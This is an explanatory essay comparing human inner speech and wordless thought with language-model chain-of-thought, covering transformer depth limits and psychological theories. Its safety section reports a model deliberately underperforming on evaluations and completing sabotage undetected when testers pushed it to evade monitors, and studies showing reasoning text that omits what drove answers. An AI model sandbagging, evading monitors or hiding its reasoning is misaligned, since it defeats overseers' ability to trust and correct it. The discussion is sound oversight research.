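# Human inner speech and nonverbal thought as an analogy for model reasoning

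## The question and the terms it needs

Inner speech is the experience of silently talking to oneself. Many people notice it when they rehearse a phone number, plan an awkward conversation or work through a sum. Before answering a hard question, large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write out their working, sometimes at great length, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. This looks similar to inner speech from the outside, so people are tempted to draw conclusions about models from how humans think. If humans need words to think hard, perhaps machines do too, and anyone who reads a machine's words can follow its reasoning. But if humans often think hard without words, a capable machine might also manage without them, and reading its chain of thought would be a poor way to supervise it.

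### One sum, three ways

One person works out 27 × 14 by silently saying that ten twenty-sevens are two hundred and seventy, four twenty-sevens are a hundred and eight, and together they make three hundred and seventy-eight. Another, who has practised for years on an abacus, pictures the frame, slides imaginary beads and reads 378 off the columns. A language model writes "27 × 10 = 270, 27 × 4 = 108, 270 + 108 = 378" and then gives its answer. All three split the problem up and have to keep the 270 somewhere while they work out the 108.

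A person who talks silently to themselves is using inner speech. The most accepted definition, according to *Automation Inner Speech as an Anthropomorphic Feature Affecting Human Trust*, comes from Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015), in *Inner Speech*: "the subjective experience of language in the absence of overt and audible articulation". Because this defines inner speech as an experience, only the person having it can observe it directly. It is also unclear where inner speech ends. Some psychologists describe a scale from full silent sentences to a condensed form without sound or grammar. *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia* puts "thinking in pure meaning" at the condensed end, where it is hard to say what remains of speech.

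People seem to use words to hold numbers in mind during ordinary mental arithmetic. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* reviews experiments in which people calculate while doing a second task. Their arithmetic suffers most when the second task occupies either general attention or the "phonological loop", a short-term store for speech sounds. Calculations that involve carrying or borrowing place greater demands on both.

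The abacus user is thinking nonverbally, which means thinking without the words of a natural language, whether or not the thinker is conscious of it. Nonverbal thought includes mental pictures and unsymbolized thinking, a reported experience of having a definite thought with no words, images or other symbols in it. It would also include a "language of thought", the sentence-like inner code that some philosophers propose. There is experimental evidence for the mental abacus. *Neural Plasticity following Abacus Training in Humans* describes an experiment by Hatano and colleagues in which experts added ten numbers of three to five digits each while being asked questions. They could answer simple non-mathematical questions without slowing down or making more errors, but they found questions about numbers very hard. *Abacus in the Brain* describes a skilled user who, after a stroke, was asked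 to hold digits in mind while looking at pictures. She got 12 trials right when the pictures showed faces or grey rectangles and 6 when they showed abacus figures. One patient is weak evidence, but the interference is what one would expect if she was storing digits as beads.

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its answer, and the answer can draw on that text. It has been compared to human thought from the start. Wei and colleagues, whose 2022 paper made the technique well known, asked readers to consider their own thought process when solving a multi-step word problem (quoted in *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, 2026). The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still introduces the idea with what people think, usually silently, when they work out the price of a piece of fruit. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned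 about it?*, instead compares it to the working a person jots down during a hard maths problem. Notes on paper are the closer match, and the match doesn't depend on the model experiencing anything. Like notes, a chain of thought exists outside the calculation that produced it, the model takes it back in as input, and other people can read it.

### Why long computations pass through text

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token takes one forward pass through a stack of layers. The text so far enters the bottom layer as numbers, each layer performs a fixed calculation on what it receives from below, and the top layer produces a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and starts the next pass.

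In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, a layer can use results only from lower layers, both at the current token and at earlier ones. A result from the top layer can therefore reach the bottom layers only as a written token.

Suppose a model has 60 layers, each layer can do one step of a problem, and the problem has 1,000 steps that each need the result of the step before. One pass completes 60 steps. To continue, the model has to write down something that carries the intermediate result and read it on the next pass. Making the layers wider doesn't help, because width only lets a layer do more operations in parallel, and step 61 cannot start until step 60 has finished.

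Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. A transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision that answers directly can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰. These are the problems that modest-sized circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a depth that stays the same however long the input grows. If the transformer can write T steps before answering, and its internal vectors can grow slowly with the length of the text, it can solve anything that a circuit of T gates can solve. If the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input length, the model can still solve only problems in AC⁰.

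Those theorems show what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights, but training might not find that setting. Li and colleagues therefore also trained transformers on four tasks. Shallow models learned modular addition, which splits easily into parallel parts. The other three tasks appear to need one step after another, such as tracking the order of five objects through a long run of shuffles. On these, models that wrote out their steps succeeded once their depth passed a small threshold, while models that didn't either needed many layers or failed.

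Counting layers is a rough measure, since designers differ on what makes up a layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, instead count elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, along the longest path without a readable intermediate result. They call this count opaque serial depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models, it is at most 4,490 operations in the smallest version and at most 11,662 in the largest. In a standard transformer with L layers, internal vectors of size D and a text of T tokens, the depth grows in proportion to L(log T + log D), so a longer text hardly changes it. In latent reasoning, where a model feeds its internal numbers back into itself instead of writing tokens, the depth is multiplied by the number of such steps.

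Several thousand operations is a high limit, and the argument doesn't imply that a model must write anything down for a calculation as small as 27 × 14. Models do calculate inside a pass, but their methods don't resemble those of either of the two people. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and proposed that the models add by manipulating those helices. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports a related mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B, which uses circular representations of numbers to answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?"

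The size of the limit also depends on the model's design, and designs have begun to change. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra partly with "recurrent depth", also known as a looped transformer, in which the numbers go through the same block of layers several times before the next token appears. Running the whole stack k times multiplies the depth by k, as Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* explains. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied to critics that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which Hashim takes to mean that the model must still write down much of its reasoning. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a test in which Astra, with written reasoning switched off, could follow chains of arithmetic steps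 roughly four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol could, and seven times as long as GPT-4 could. This result fits poorly with Pachocki's figure, but depth need not be the explanation, because better training can get more out of the same number of layers. A loop that runs a limited number of times also raises the limit without removing it.

### The safety argument

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues base an argument about oversight on the depth limit. The paper has some forty authors, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They argue roughly that the gravest harms an AI system could do, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or copying itself out of its developer's computers unnoticed, require planning. Planning requires working memory, a place to store intermediate results and return to them. In a transformer, any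 sufficiently long chain of such results has to go through the chain of thought. Because models first learn by predicting human writing, they tend to use words there much as people do. They conclude that an overseer, usually a second program, can read the plan and block it.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons for optimism. On some tasks, a model fails unless it writes out its reasoning. On others, it could succeed without doing so but has a propensity from training to write its reasoning out anyway. This propensity is useful but fragile, since a model might drop it after learning that someone is reading.

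They also concede that the incriminating part of the reasoning may not appear in the text, even if some of the reasoning must. Heavy training on results alone could make the text less legible as English. It is also unclear whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

OpenAI's tests of Astra fit the division between need and propensity fairly well. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. The company found no sign of reasoning concealed inside unrelated text, and suggests that the danger may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning, where the depth argument offers no protection. The reassurance about harder tasks depends on how well the company searched for hidden reasoning.

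Korbak and colleagues borrow terms from psychology ("thinking out loud", "working memory"), but they base their claim that models must write out some of their reasoning on the transformer architecture. The claim therefore doesn't depend on whether humans have inner speech.

### Four properties that are easy to run together

When people say that a model "thinks in words", they may mean any of four things. They may mean that its reasoning is verbal, in the words of a natural language, or that it is serial, with each step needing the result of the one before. They may also mean that others can read the reasoning, or that the record of it is faithful, which means that it reflects what determined the answer. Any one of these can be true without the other three.

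Someone who recalls at once that 7 × 8 is 56 may silently add "seven sevens are forty-nine, and seven more". The remark is verbal, but nobody else can hear it, the answer came in a single step, and the calculation it describes never took place. The abacus expert's bead movements are serial, but they involve no words and give a bystander nothing to read. If the expert later explains the sum by the method taught at school, the explanation is wrong. A pupil who copies 378 from a neighbour and then draws a neat rectangle cut into strips has produced working that any teacher can read, but it contains no words and is unrelated to how the pupil got the answer. A file holding every number that a model computed in the one short pass that returned 56 would illustrate faithfulness alone. It would leave nothing out, but nobody could make sense of it by looking.

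Real cases mix the properties less neatly. *Sequential Neural Processes in Abacus Mental Addition* notes that trained abacus users who are not yet experts move their fingers while they calculate in their heads, so an observer can partly see a nonverbal process. Redwood Research discusses the reverse, a chain of thought that becomes garbled over training. It is still text, and the answer may still depend on it, but people can no longer follow it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) separately from coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning behind the answer).

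The hardest case for the safety argument is text that is verbal, serial, readable and even necessary, yet omits something that mattered. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) found this in a medical task where models diagnosed patients from symptoms, laboratory values and personal characteristics. The team compared how often a model reached the correct diagnosis with and without a given detail in the record. The gap between the two rates is a minimum for how often that detail changed the result. They then kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without a chain of thought, which rules out the possibility that the text merely justified an answer the model already had. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses, and another clinical detail influenced at least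 24%. The chains of thought almost never mentioned either influence.

Bürger and colleagues offer an explanation that fits the depth argument. A model might need written steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units, and then process a further detail within a single pass. It would need the writing to reach its answer, but not to process the detail an overseer wants to know about.

### Three claims

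Much of the disagreement over the human analogy comes from treating three claims as one:

- All capable cognition must be verbal. Any person or machine that solves hard problems does so in the words of a natural language.
- Current models need text for long computations, because of how their layers connect.
- Models trained on text will tend to reason in it, including where they have no need to.

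Evidence from people bears directly on the claim about all cognition, since one solid case of hard thinking without words would refute it. The mental abacus is a candidate, though a narrow one, because it is a drilled skill for one kind of problem. Human evidence has almost no bearing on whether current models need text, because that depends on engineering choices that can be changed.

The analogy could be most useful for the claim about tendency, but it could also mislead there. Models learn from what people have written, which is only part of what people thought. If much human reasoning is never put into words, the training text is an incomplete record of it, and a model could pick up the habits of both writing steps out and leaving things out.

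Korbak and colleagues' argument depends only on the two claims about models and some assurance that the text is readable and faithful enough. Proof that people can think hard without words would not refute their case for today's transformers, but it would remove one reason to expect that the next design will also have to think in words.

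## Theories of what inner speech does for thinking

The American psychologist John B. Watson came closer than any other major theorist to holding that all thinking is verbal. He founded behaviourism, which held that psychology should study only what an observer can record. A person who sits still and thinks poses a problem for this view, because there seems to be nothing to record. Watson answered that the person is behaving, but in movements too small to see.

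### Thinking as reduced speech

Watson wrote in his textbook that "thought is the action of language mechanisms", by which he meant muscles (quoted by a critic, Otis, 1920). In *Is Thinking Merely the Action of Language Mechanisms?*, Watson (1920) partly withdrew this claim, saying that he had exaggerated for the benefit of beginners. He now held that people think with the whole body, through silent speech and anything that can stand in for it, such as a shrug or the small finger movements of a deaf person who signs. He still concluded that thinking is "largely a verbal process".

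Watson's main argument was about continuity. Young children talk aloud while they work something out. Later only their lips move, and later still an onlooker sees nothing. He saw no reason to suppose that the process changes its character when it stops being visible. Similarly, if a man fumbles with a trick cigarette case for two minutes, takes it into an empty room and comes out half an hour later with it open, everyone assumes that he kept fumbling in there.

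Adults can also go back to thinking aloud. Watson asked a visiting colleague to do so about an unfamiliar object, a curved metal pan on a stand. The colleague guessed that it was an invalid's table, then a failed invention, then something for weighing a baby. After two days he remembered that the landlady was a hairdresser and realized that the curve would fit a customer's neck. Watson compared the false starts to those of a rat in a maze.

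The physical evidence was thin. Watson's colleague Karl Lashley recorded tongue movements and found that whispering a sentence and silently thinking it produced tracings that differed only in size. But if the subject did some other work in between, the two tracings no longer matched. Watson replied that people can say the same word with many different combinations of muscles. That may be true, but then neither a match nor a mismatch could count against his theory.

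Stopping the muscles would be a better test. Watson remarked that nobody had tried binding a deaf person's hands and arms and then giving them an arithmetic problem. In 1946 an anaesthesiologist, Scott Smith, was restrained far more thoroughly for an unrelated reason. Anaesthetists had begun to use curare, a paralysing drug, and some believed it also made patients unconscious, so Smith had his colleagues paralyse him with a purified extract while he was awake.

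The Curious Clinicians' *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself* reports that Smith's infusion began at 2:11 pm and that by 2:20 he could not speak. At 2:26 he was still answering questions correctly with small movements. He then lost the ability to make those movements or breathe, and at 2:45 his colleagues put a tube into his windpipe. After the drug wore off, he reported that his mind had stayed clear. Thirty years later he still remembered feeling that he was drowning, and that the few seconds needed to insert the tube had seemed unusually long. Smith and his colleagues published the case in 1947.

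Smith solved no hard problems while paralysed, and the evidence for the minutes when he could not signal is his own memory. A 2015 experiment by Schuller and colleagues, described in Higher Plane of Anesthesia's *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*, partly fills that gap. They paralysed ten volunteers but used a cuff to keep the drug out of one forearm, so the volunteers could answer questions by hand signals while paralysed. Watson could have objected that the forearm muscles still worked, an objection he could hardly have made about any muscle in Smith's case.

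This is strong evidence against the idea that thinking happens in the muscles, but much weaker evidence against the idea that thinking is verbal, because curare acts where nerves meet muscles and does not stop the brain from preparing speech. *The ConDialInt Model* describes a modern view in which inner speech goes through all the stages of speaking that come before movement. If this view is right, Smith may have talked to himself silently throughout. Watson could not easily have made this argument, since he had insisted in *Image and Affection in Behavior* that "there are no centrally initiated processes".

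### Speech turned inward

Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist, agreed with Watson that the way to understand silent speech was to find the link between it and talking aloud, but he thought Watson was wrong to pick whispering. He found that whispering has almost the same structure as ordinary speech and that children rarely do it spontaneously before school age. In *Thinking and Speaking*, he argued that the link is the running commentary young children keep up while they play, which psychologists now call private speech.

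On Vygotsky's account, thought and speech begin separately. Chimpanzees use sticks to reach fruit, and infants of ten to twelve months solve similar problems, without language. Babies babble and call out for social reasons that have little to do with reasoning. At about the age of two, thought and speech begin to combine. Adults talk a child through a task, the child starts to give herself the same kind of guidance aloud, and eventually she does so silently. Vygotsky pictured thought and speech in adults as two overlapping circles. Verbal thought is the overlap, and a "vast area of thought" lies outside it, including much of the thinking involved in using tools.

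The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, by contrast, thought private speech showed that a child had not yet learned to take account of listeners, and he expected it to die out. Vygotsky (1934), in *Thinking and Speech*, describes experiments meant to decide between the two explanations. If Piaget was right, children freed from social demands should talk to themselves more. Vygotsky's team put children among others who were deaf or spoke a foreign language, and most stopped talking to themselves. The rest did so, on average, an eighth as much as before. When the team isolated children or put them with strangers, private speech fell to about a sixth of its earlier level. It fell by a similar amount when loud music drowned out the children's voices or the experimenters told them to whisper.

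Vygotsky concluded that private speech grows out of conversation and has not yet fully separated from it. The results count against Piaget, but they do not show that private speech later becomes inner speech. Between the ages of three and seven, children talk to themselves less and less, and what they do say becomes harder for others to follow. Vygotsky inferred the change to inner speech by assuming that this trend continues after the speech becomes inaudible.

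Vygotsky argued that inner speech has a grammar of its own. People waiting for a tram say "It's coming" and not "The tram that we are waiting for is coming", because everyone knows the subject. People talking to themselves always know the subject, so they can always leave it out. Single words also take on private associations that no dictionary would give. Vygotsky thought that a listener who could hear inner speech would not understand it, since its only audience is the speaker. He placed thought itself a level deeper than inner speech. A person who remembers a barefoot boy in a blue shirt running down the street has the whole scene in mind at once and has to break it up to describe it, so putting a thought into words reshapes it.

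Later research supports parts of this theory. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough report that children's private speech varies with task difficulty. In one study, children who used more of it on a planning puzzle were also more prone to confuse similar-sounding words in memory, a sign of silent verbal rehearsal. But private speech has other uses, including pretend play and practice for social encounters, and many adults never give it up. These findings damage the theory much less than if private speech had turned out to be unrelated to how children manage difficult tasks.

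Charles Fernyhough, a British psychologist, made Vygotsky's end point, a condensed form with little sound or grammar, one end of the scale that has full silent sentences at the other. Expanded inner speech also keeps the back-and-forth of conversation, while condensed inner speech can contain several points of view at once. He proposes that condensed speech is the default and that people shift towards the expanded form under stress or during demanding tasks.

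If Fernyhough is right, people are most likely to think in something like readable sentences when a problem is hard, which would help anyone who hopes to follow difficult reasoning by listening to inner speech. But his account of highly condensed speech is difficult to test. If a person reports a definite thought without any words in it, Fernyhough can call it highly condensed speech and someone else can call it unsymbolized thinking, and it is not obvious what observation would show which is correct.

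### Sentence-like thought without English

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in the 1970s that people think in sentences of an inner language, not in English or any other spoken language. *Developing Self-Awareness in Robots via Inner Speech* summarises his language of thought hypothesis, in which simple concepts combine by rules of grammar into thoughts, in an inner code that philosophers call mentalese.

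"Sentence-like" here means only that a thought has separate parts combined in a structure. Anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. This is easy to explain if the thought has parts for the dog, the cat and the chasing, and a structure that fixes who chased whom, because swapping the dog and the cat gives the other thought. If thoughts had no parts, it would be a coincidence that people who can have one of these thoughts can also have the other. A formula such as CHASED(dog, cat) has the necessary structure and doesn't need to be pronounced.

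Fodor's best-known argument that the code is not English is based on how children learn English. To learn what "dog" means, a child has to guess which things the word applies to and check the guess against what people say. She has to form the guess in a code she already has, which cannot be the language she is still learning. Ambiguity also suggests that the code is not English. "I saw the man with the telescope" has two meanings, but a person who thinks it is rarely in doubt about who had the telescope.

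The learning argument implies that a great many concepts are innate, because it requires every new word to match something the child can already represent. Critics find this hard to believe of a concept like "carburettor". The argument from structure is stronger, but it doesn't show that all thought is sentence-like. Maps and mental pictures also carry information, and the abacus expert's beads look more like a picture than a sentence. The most serious challenge to Fodor's view would be a convincing explanation of how people recombine ideas without using reusable parts.

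On this view, inner speech is roughly a translation of thinking that has already happened in mentalese. The robotics paper calls inner speech a critical dimension of the language of thought because both have syntax, but two codes can both have syntax and still be different. Reasoning in mentalese could be serial, orderly and even logically valid without producing any words for an observer to read.

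### Language as a link between separate systems

Many cognitive scientists treat language as a channel for getting thoughts into and out of the mind. In *The cognitive functions of language* (2002), the philosopher Peter Carruthers tries to give language a larger role without returning to Watson's view. He assumes that much of the mind consists of modules, specialised systems that each handle one kind of information, such as the shape of a room or other people's intentions. He then asks how people combine the outputs of different modules.

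Carruthers proposes that the language system combines results from several mental modules. The part that produces speech builds these results into one sentence. The part that understands speech can then take the sentence apart and pass its content back to the modules, which work on it further. In his earlier *Thinking in language?*, Carruthers described language as a possible "lingua franca" for these systems. He argues that mental pictures could not do the same because vision sends information to the modules that handle concepts but does not receive information from them.

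His theory also covers thought without inner speech, because the combining takes place in a structure of words and grammar that need not have any sound. If the mind adds sound, the person experiences inner speech and the thought is usually conscious. Otherwise, the thought is still in a natural language, but the thinker does not notice.

The background evidence comes from a 1986 experiment in which Ken Cheng let rats find food in a rectangular box, disoriented them and put them back. Differences in the walls' colour or pattern and strong smells in some corners gave the rats enough information to find the right corner. But they searched equally often in the two corners that had the same shape, for instance with a long wall on the left and a short one on the right. Rats can use colour and smell in other tasks, so the difficulty seems to lie in combining them with the shape of the box. Children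 who have not yet learned to talk behave similarly. Adults can combine such information in the thought "left of the blue wall". Carruthers's main direct evidence is an experiment by Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues (1999) that tested adults on the same kind of problem while keeping their language system busy.

He also argues from archaeology. Early humans made sophisticated stone tools, but they seem not to have designed different points for different prey, carved tools from bone or worn ornaments. Artifacts that combine knowledge of animals, materials and people appear with modern humans, at about the time he dates the origin of language. This is suggestive at best, because language and the new artifacts may have a common cause.

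James Hampton objects in *Language's role in enabling abstract, logical thought* (2002) that people sometimes combine information from different modules without language, and that putting two kinds of knowledge into one sentence does not always produce a coherent thought, as the grammatical sentence "The number seven is jealous" shows. The first point is more serious, since one clear case of combination without language would show that language is not the only link between modules. The theory also depends on the mind having modules of the right kind, which many psychologists doubt.

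Carruthers limits his claim to how human minds happen to work. He explicitly denies that only natural language could do this job in every kind of mind. Even if he is right about people, a machine that combined information differently would not need sentences.

### Words as tools

O'Brien and Opie (2002), in *Internalizing communication*, accept that language helps people think but regard words as "a tool we think with" rather than the medium of thought. The philosopher Andy Clark had already developed a similar view. As Carruthers describes it, each single thought can exist without a sentence, but some long stretches of reasoning depend on language. Writing an idea down lets the writer look at it again without having to remember it, and working on paper makes it possible to do sums that would overload memory. Inner speech provides some of the same help.

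Research on working memory provides a specific mechanism for part of this. In the model that Alderson-Day and Fernyhough describe, speech sounds held in memory fade within one or two seconds unless the person silently repeats them. People remember fewer words from a list when the words take longer to say, as expected if they must repeat the whole list before the first word fades.

Language may also give people procedures that they could not otherwise follow. Carruthers suggests that someone who has taken a logic course may be able to make steps between sentences that she could not make between the underlying thoughts. The philosopher Keith Frankish adds that a person can put a claim into words, decide to accept it and make it a policy to reason from it, even if she would not otherwise have come to believe it.

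Clark's account is the closest human parallel to the argument that transformers need text for long computations. In both, the key requirement is a place to store intermediate results. But Clark's account doesn't require those results to be in words, and a diagram or a row of imaginary beads might work as well. It would count against the account if people deprived of words and every substitute could still do long calculations as easily as before.

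Gary Lupyan, an American psychologist, argues that words influence single thoughts as well as long chains of them. Seeing a dog tends to call up the word "dog", and his label-feedback hypothesis is that the word then changes the brain's representation of the animal. It strengthens the features that distinguish dogs from other things and weakens the details of this particular dog. For a moment, the thinker represents the dog as a clearer example of its category than she would from sight alone. This should help her sort things by one abstract property, but it might hinder a task that depends on the details.

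Language could also have a lasting effect on thinking, rather than a momentary one. Carruthers discusses speakers of Yucatec, a Mayan language that treats many nouns as names of substances. They tend to group objects by material, whereas English speakers group them by shape. Learning Yucatec may have trained their attention years ago, in which case they don't need words to sort the objects. The momentary effect Lupyan proposes depends on the label being active at the time, so it should weaken when something interferes with naming. If such interference never weakens the effect, his account is wrong.

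### What the theories predict

Psychologists can interfere with inner speech through articulatory suppression, which means having a person repeat a word aloud while doing a task. They can also study people who have lost language through brain damage, or ask people to say their thoughts aloud. Several of the predictions below are inferences from the mechanisms the theorists proposed, rather than predictions they made themselves.

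| Theory | If something blocks inner speech | If a person loses language | If a person speaks their thoughts aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson: thinking is mostly reduced speech | Most thinking suffers, unless gestures or other movements take over | Most thinking goes too, apart from what gestures can carry | Little changes, because it is the same process made audible |
| Vygotsky: social speech turns inward | Planning and self-control suffer, especially on hard tasks; practical thinking continues | Verbal thought suffers; the thinking outside the overlap survives | The person has to fill out and reorganise the thought, which may change it |
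| Fernyhough: inner speech is expanded or condensed | Expanded speech suffers most; condensed speech may continue | Inner dialogue suffers; the theory is vague about what remains | Easy thinking changes more than hard thinking, which is already closer to full speech |
| Fodor: thinking uses an inner code | Memory for words suffers; reasoning itself does not | Reasoning survives, though the person cannot express it in words | Translation takes effort and may leave things out, but the underlying reasoning is the same |
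| Carruthers: language links separate systems | Combining different kinds of information suffers if the task occupies the whole language system; repeating one word may not be enough | Each system still works, but the person struggles to combine their results | Thoughts that combine systems come out easily; the work inside each system stays hidden |
| Clark: words are tools for extended reasoning | Long chains of steps suffer; single thoughts do not | The same, unless diagrams or other aids replace words | Hard tasks may get easier, because speech helps to hold intermediate results |
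| Lupyan: labels sharpen categories | Sorting by one abstract property gets harder | The same difficulty, and it lasts | Naming makes categories clearer and may blur individual details |

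## How often people report thinking in words

The theories above differ on what inner speech does, but most assume that adults have a good deal of it. The amount is hard to measure, because people asked "how often do you talk to yourself?" have to add up thousands of moments they never counted. Russell Hurlburt, a psychologist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tries to avoid this problem with Descriptive Experience Sampling (DES), in which participants describe one moment at a time.

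### A beep, a note and an interview

A participant goes about her day carrying a beeper that sounds at random moments, so she can't prepare for it. After each beep, she tries to note what she was experiencing in the last second or two before it. Within 24 hours, interviewers go through the notes with her. They ask what she was experiencing, if anything, and steer her away from remarks about how she usually thinks. They don't ask "were you talking to yourself?", because the question might put the idea into her head, and they don't explain the categories they will use later.

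One interviewer then writes a description of each moment, which the others comment on and correct. In *Comparing incomparables*, Brinthaupt, Morin and Uttl (2024) describe a further meeting after the last day of sampling, where all the interviewers refine the descriptions again. Finally, coders independently decide which kinds of experience each description contains.

Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt used this method with 30 college students in *The Phenomena of Inner Experience* (2008). Each student carried the beeper on three days and heard six beeps a day. Inner speech occurred in 26% of the sampled moments, according to *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia*, and unsymbolized thinking in about 22%. The other common kinds of experience were inner seeing (mental pictures), feeling (experiencing an emotion) and sensory awareness (attending to a sensory detail, such as the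 colour of a cup, for no practical purpose). Each occurred in roughly a quarter of the moments or more.

The shares add up to more than 100% because one moment can contain several kinds of experience. Suppose the beeper sounds while a student is looking for her keys. She is silently saying "not again", picturing the kitchen counter, and feeling annoyed. Coders would count that moment under inner speech, inner seeing and feeling.

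Students also varied widely around this average. Some had no inner speech at any of their beeps, while the highest individual rate was 75%. Each student was sampled for only three days, so chance may explain part of this spread, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Why other methods give higher figures

In an early beeper study that Alderson-Day and Fernyhough describe, college students reported "interior monologue" in roughly three quarters of sampled moments, about three times the usual DES figure. As in DES, the students responded to random beeps, so poor recall of the distant past can't explain the gap. The main difference is that they filled in a short questionnaire after each beep, and nobody interviewed them about what they meant.

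General questionnaires, which don't use a beeper, tend to give high figures too. Heavey and colleagues' Nevada Inner Experience Questionnaire has people mark on a line from 0 to 100 how often they talk to themselves in their inner voice and what portion of their inner experience is in words. It asks similar questions about the other four kinds of experience. The average "portion" for each kind falls between 35% and 69%, and the five averages add up to more than 200%. The DES shares also overlap, but much less. People seem to treat the line as a loose rating of how familiar an experience is.

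Hurlburt blames the presupposition, which many people hold, that thinking is a kind of silent talking. When a questionnaire asks about their thinking, they report this belief. He and his colleagues have found that some people who expect a lot of inner speech discover little or none when they closely examine sampled moments of their experience. Hurlburt and Heavey (2015), in *Investigating Pristine Inner Experience*, accept that questionnaires can still be useful, since a score might, for example, predict anxiety without accurately describing anyone's experience.

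In a 2022 paper, Hurlburt's group compared DES with two questionnaires and called the estimates "irreconcilably discrepant". Brinthaupt and colleagues replied that they think the discrepancy comes largely from the comparison itself. One of the questionnaires, the Self-Talk Scale, which Brinthaupt helped to design, asks how often people talk to themselves in particular situations, on a scale from "never" to "very often". That is like asking how often someone carries an umbrella when it rains. The answer should be higher than the share of all days on which she carries one, but both figures can be right.

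They also argue that DES misses some inner speech because people leave out what seems irrelevant to them. In an experiment by Uttl and Kisinger, participants watched videos of car accidents and rarely mentioned that the road had been dry. When the experimenters asked directly about such details, the participants were almost always right. A DES participant might likewise describe the argument she was having in her head and never mention that it was in words. The long interview could draw this out, but it could also shape her account, and the coders work only from the interviewers' descriptions.

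The DES samples are also small. Hurlburt's group found almost no correlation between people's questionnaire scores and their DES scores. But Brinthaupt and colleagues point out that with 12 participants, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.57 to +0.57.

A larger study avoided some of these problems by using the same questions in both settings. In *Relations among questionnaire and experience sampling measures of inner speech*, Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015) had 51 students fill in a general questionnaire about their inner speech and then answer at least seven random phone alerts over two weeks. The general answers correlated with the momentary ones on only two of the questionnaire's four scales. So people's general descriptions of their inner speech only partly predict what they report from moment to moment, even without the special interview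 used in DES.

The critics' strongest points suggest that 26% is too low, and Hurlburt's suggest that 75% is too high, so the true average for students may be anywhere in between. Either figure would mean that people notice no words during many moments of ordinary waking life.

### Whether people can describe their own experience

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that better interviews can solve the problem. He and Hurlburt interviewed the same volunteer about what she was experiencing when a beeper sounded, and argued over the results in a joint book, *Describing Inner Experience? Proponent Meets Skeptic*. Schwitzgebel holds that people are bad at describing their experience, even while they are having it. One of his examples is dreaming. In the mid-twentieth century, most Americans who answered surveys said they dreamed mainly in black and white. Some decades later, most said they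 dreamed in colour. People were probably describing their dreams by comparing them with films, which had changed to colour when the dreams themselves had not. People who say they think in words may also be relying on a familiar comparison.

Hurlburt accepts much of this as a criticism of ordinary introspection, and he criticises questionnaires on similar grounds. He replies that the worst errors arise when untrained people generalise about themselves or describe something long past. A DES participant describes one moment soon after it happened, and she improves over several days as the interviewers press her on what she means. This is a reasonable answer to the dream example, but the deeper worry remains that nobody can check a description against the experience itself. Practice might make participants more accurate, or it might teach them to talk as the interviewers do, and they could sound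 equally confident either way.

Brain activity offers a partial check on these reports. Hurlburt's group had people lie in an MRI scanner and report whether they had been experiencing inner speech just before a beep. They reported inner speech at 29% of the beeps, close to the earlier figure. The researchers also prompted inner speech by having people judge rhymes. Prompted inner speech went with less activity in a part of the brain that handles sound and more in a part that helps to produce speech, while spontaneous inner speech showed a different pattern. This difference would be unlikely if the reports were meaningless, though it can't confirm any single report. It also suggests that inner speech in a laboratory task may differ from what people do when left alone.

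The disagreement is sharpest over unsymbolized thinking. *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (Nedergaard and Lupyan, 2024) retells an example from Hurlburt's research. When the beep came, a woman was wondering whether a friend would arrive in a car or a pickup truck. She reported experiencing the question as a single whole, without words or a picture of either vehicle. Hurlburt accepts such reports as accurate.

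Agustín Vicente and Fernando Martínez-Manrique propose instead that the same mental processes produce inner speech and unsymbolized thinking, but that unsymbolized thinking lacks the sound and feeling of speaking. In that case the woman's thought could have been in English without her noticing, much as Carruthers's theory allows. A more sceptical possibility is that she had no such experience, but worked out what she must have been wondering from the fact that she was waiting for a friend, and mistook that inference for a memory. People make this kind of error when they explain their own behaviour.

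Hurlburt's definition is hard to test because it works largely by excluding words, images, feelings, intentions and bodily events. The 22% figure shows that people often think without words if his reading is right, but it is no evidence of nonverbal thought if, as Vicente and Martínez-Manrique hold, a thought can be in words that nobody experiences.

### People who report little inner speech

The students with no inner speech at any beep raise the question of whether some people never have it. Nedergaard and Lupyan proposed calling this anendophasia and tested whether people who report little inner speech do worse on tasks thought to depend on it. They recruited 46 people with low scores for inner speech and 47 with high scores from 1,037 who had already answered a questionnaire about their thinking. The groups were similar in age, gender and education.

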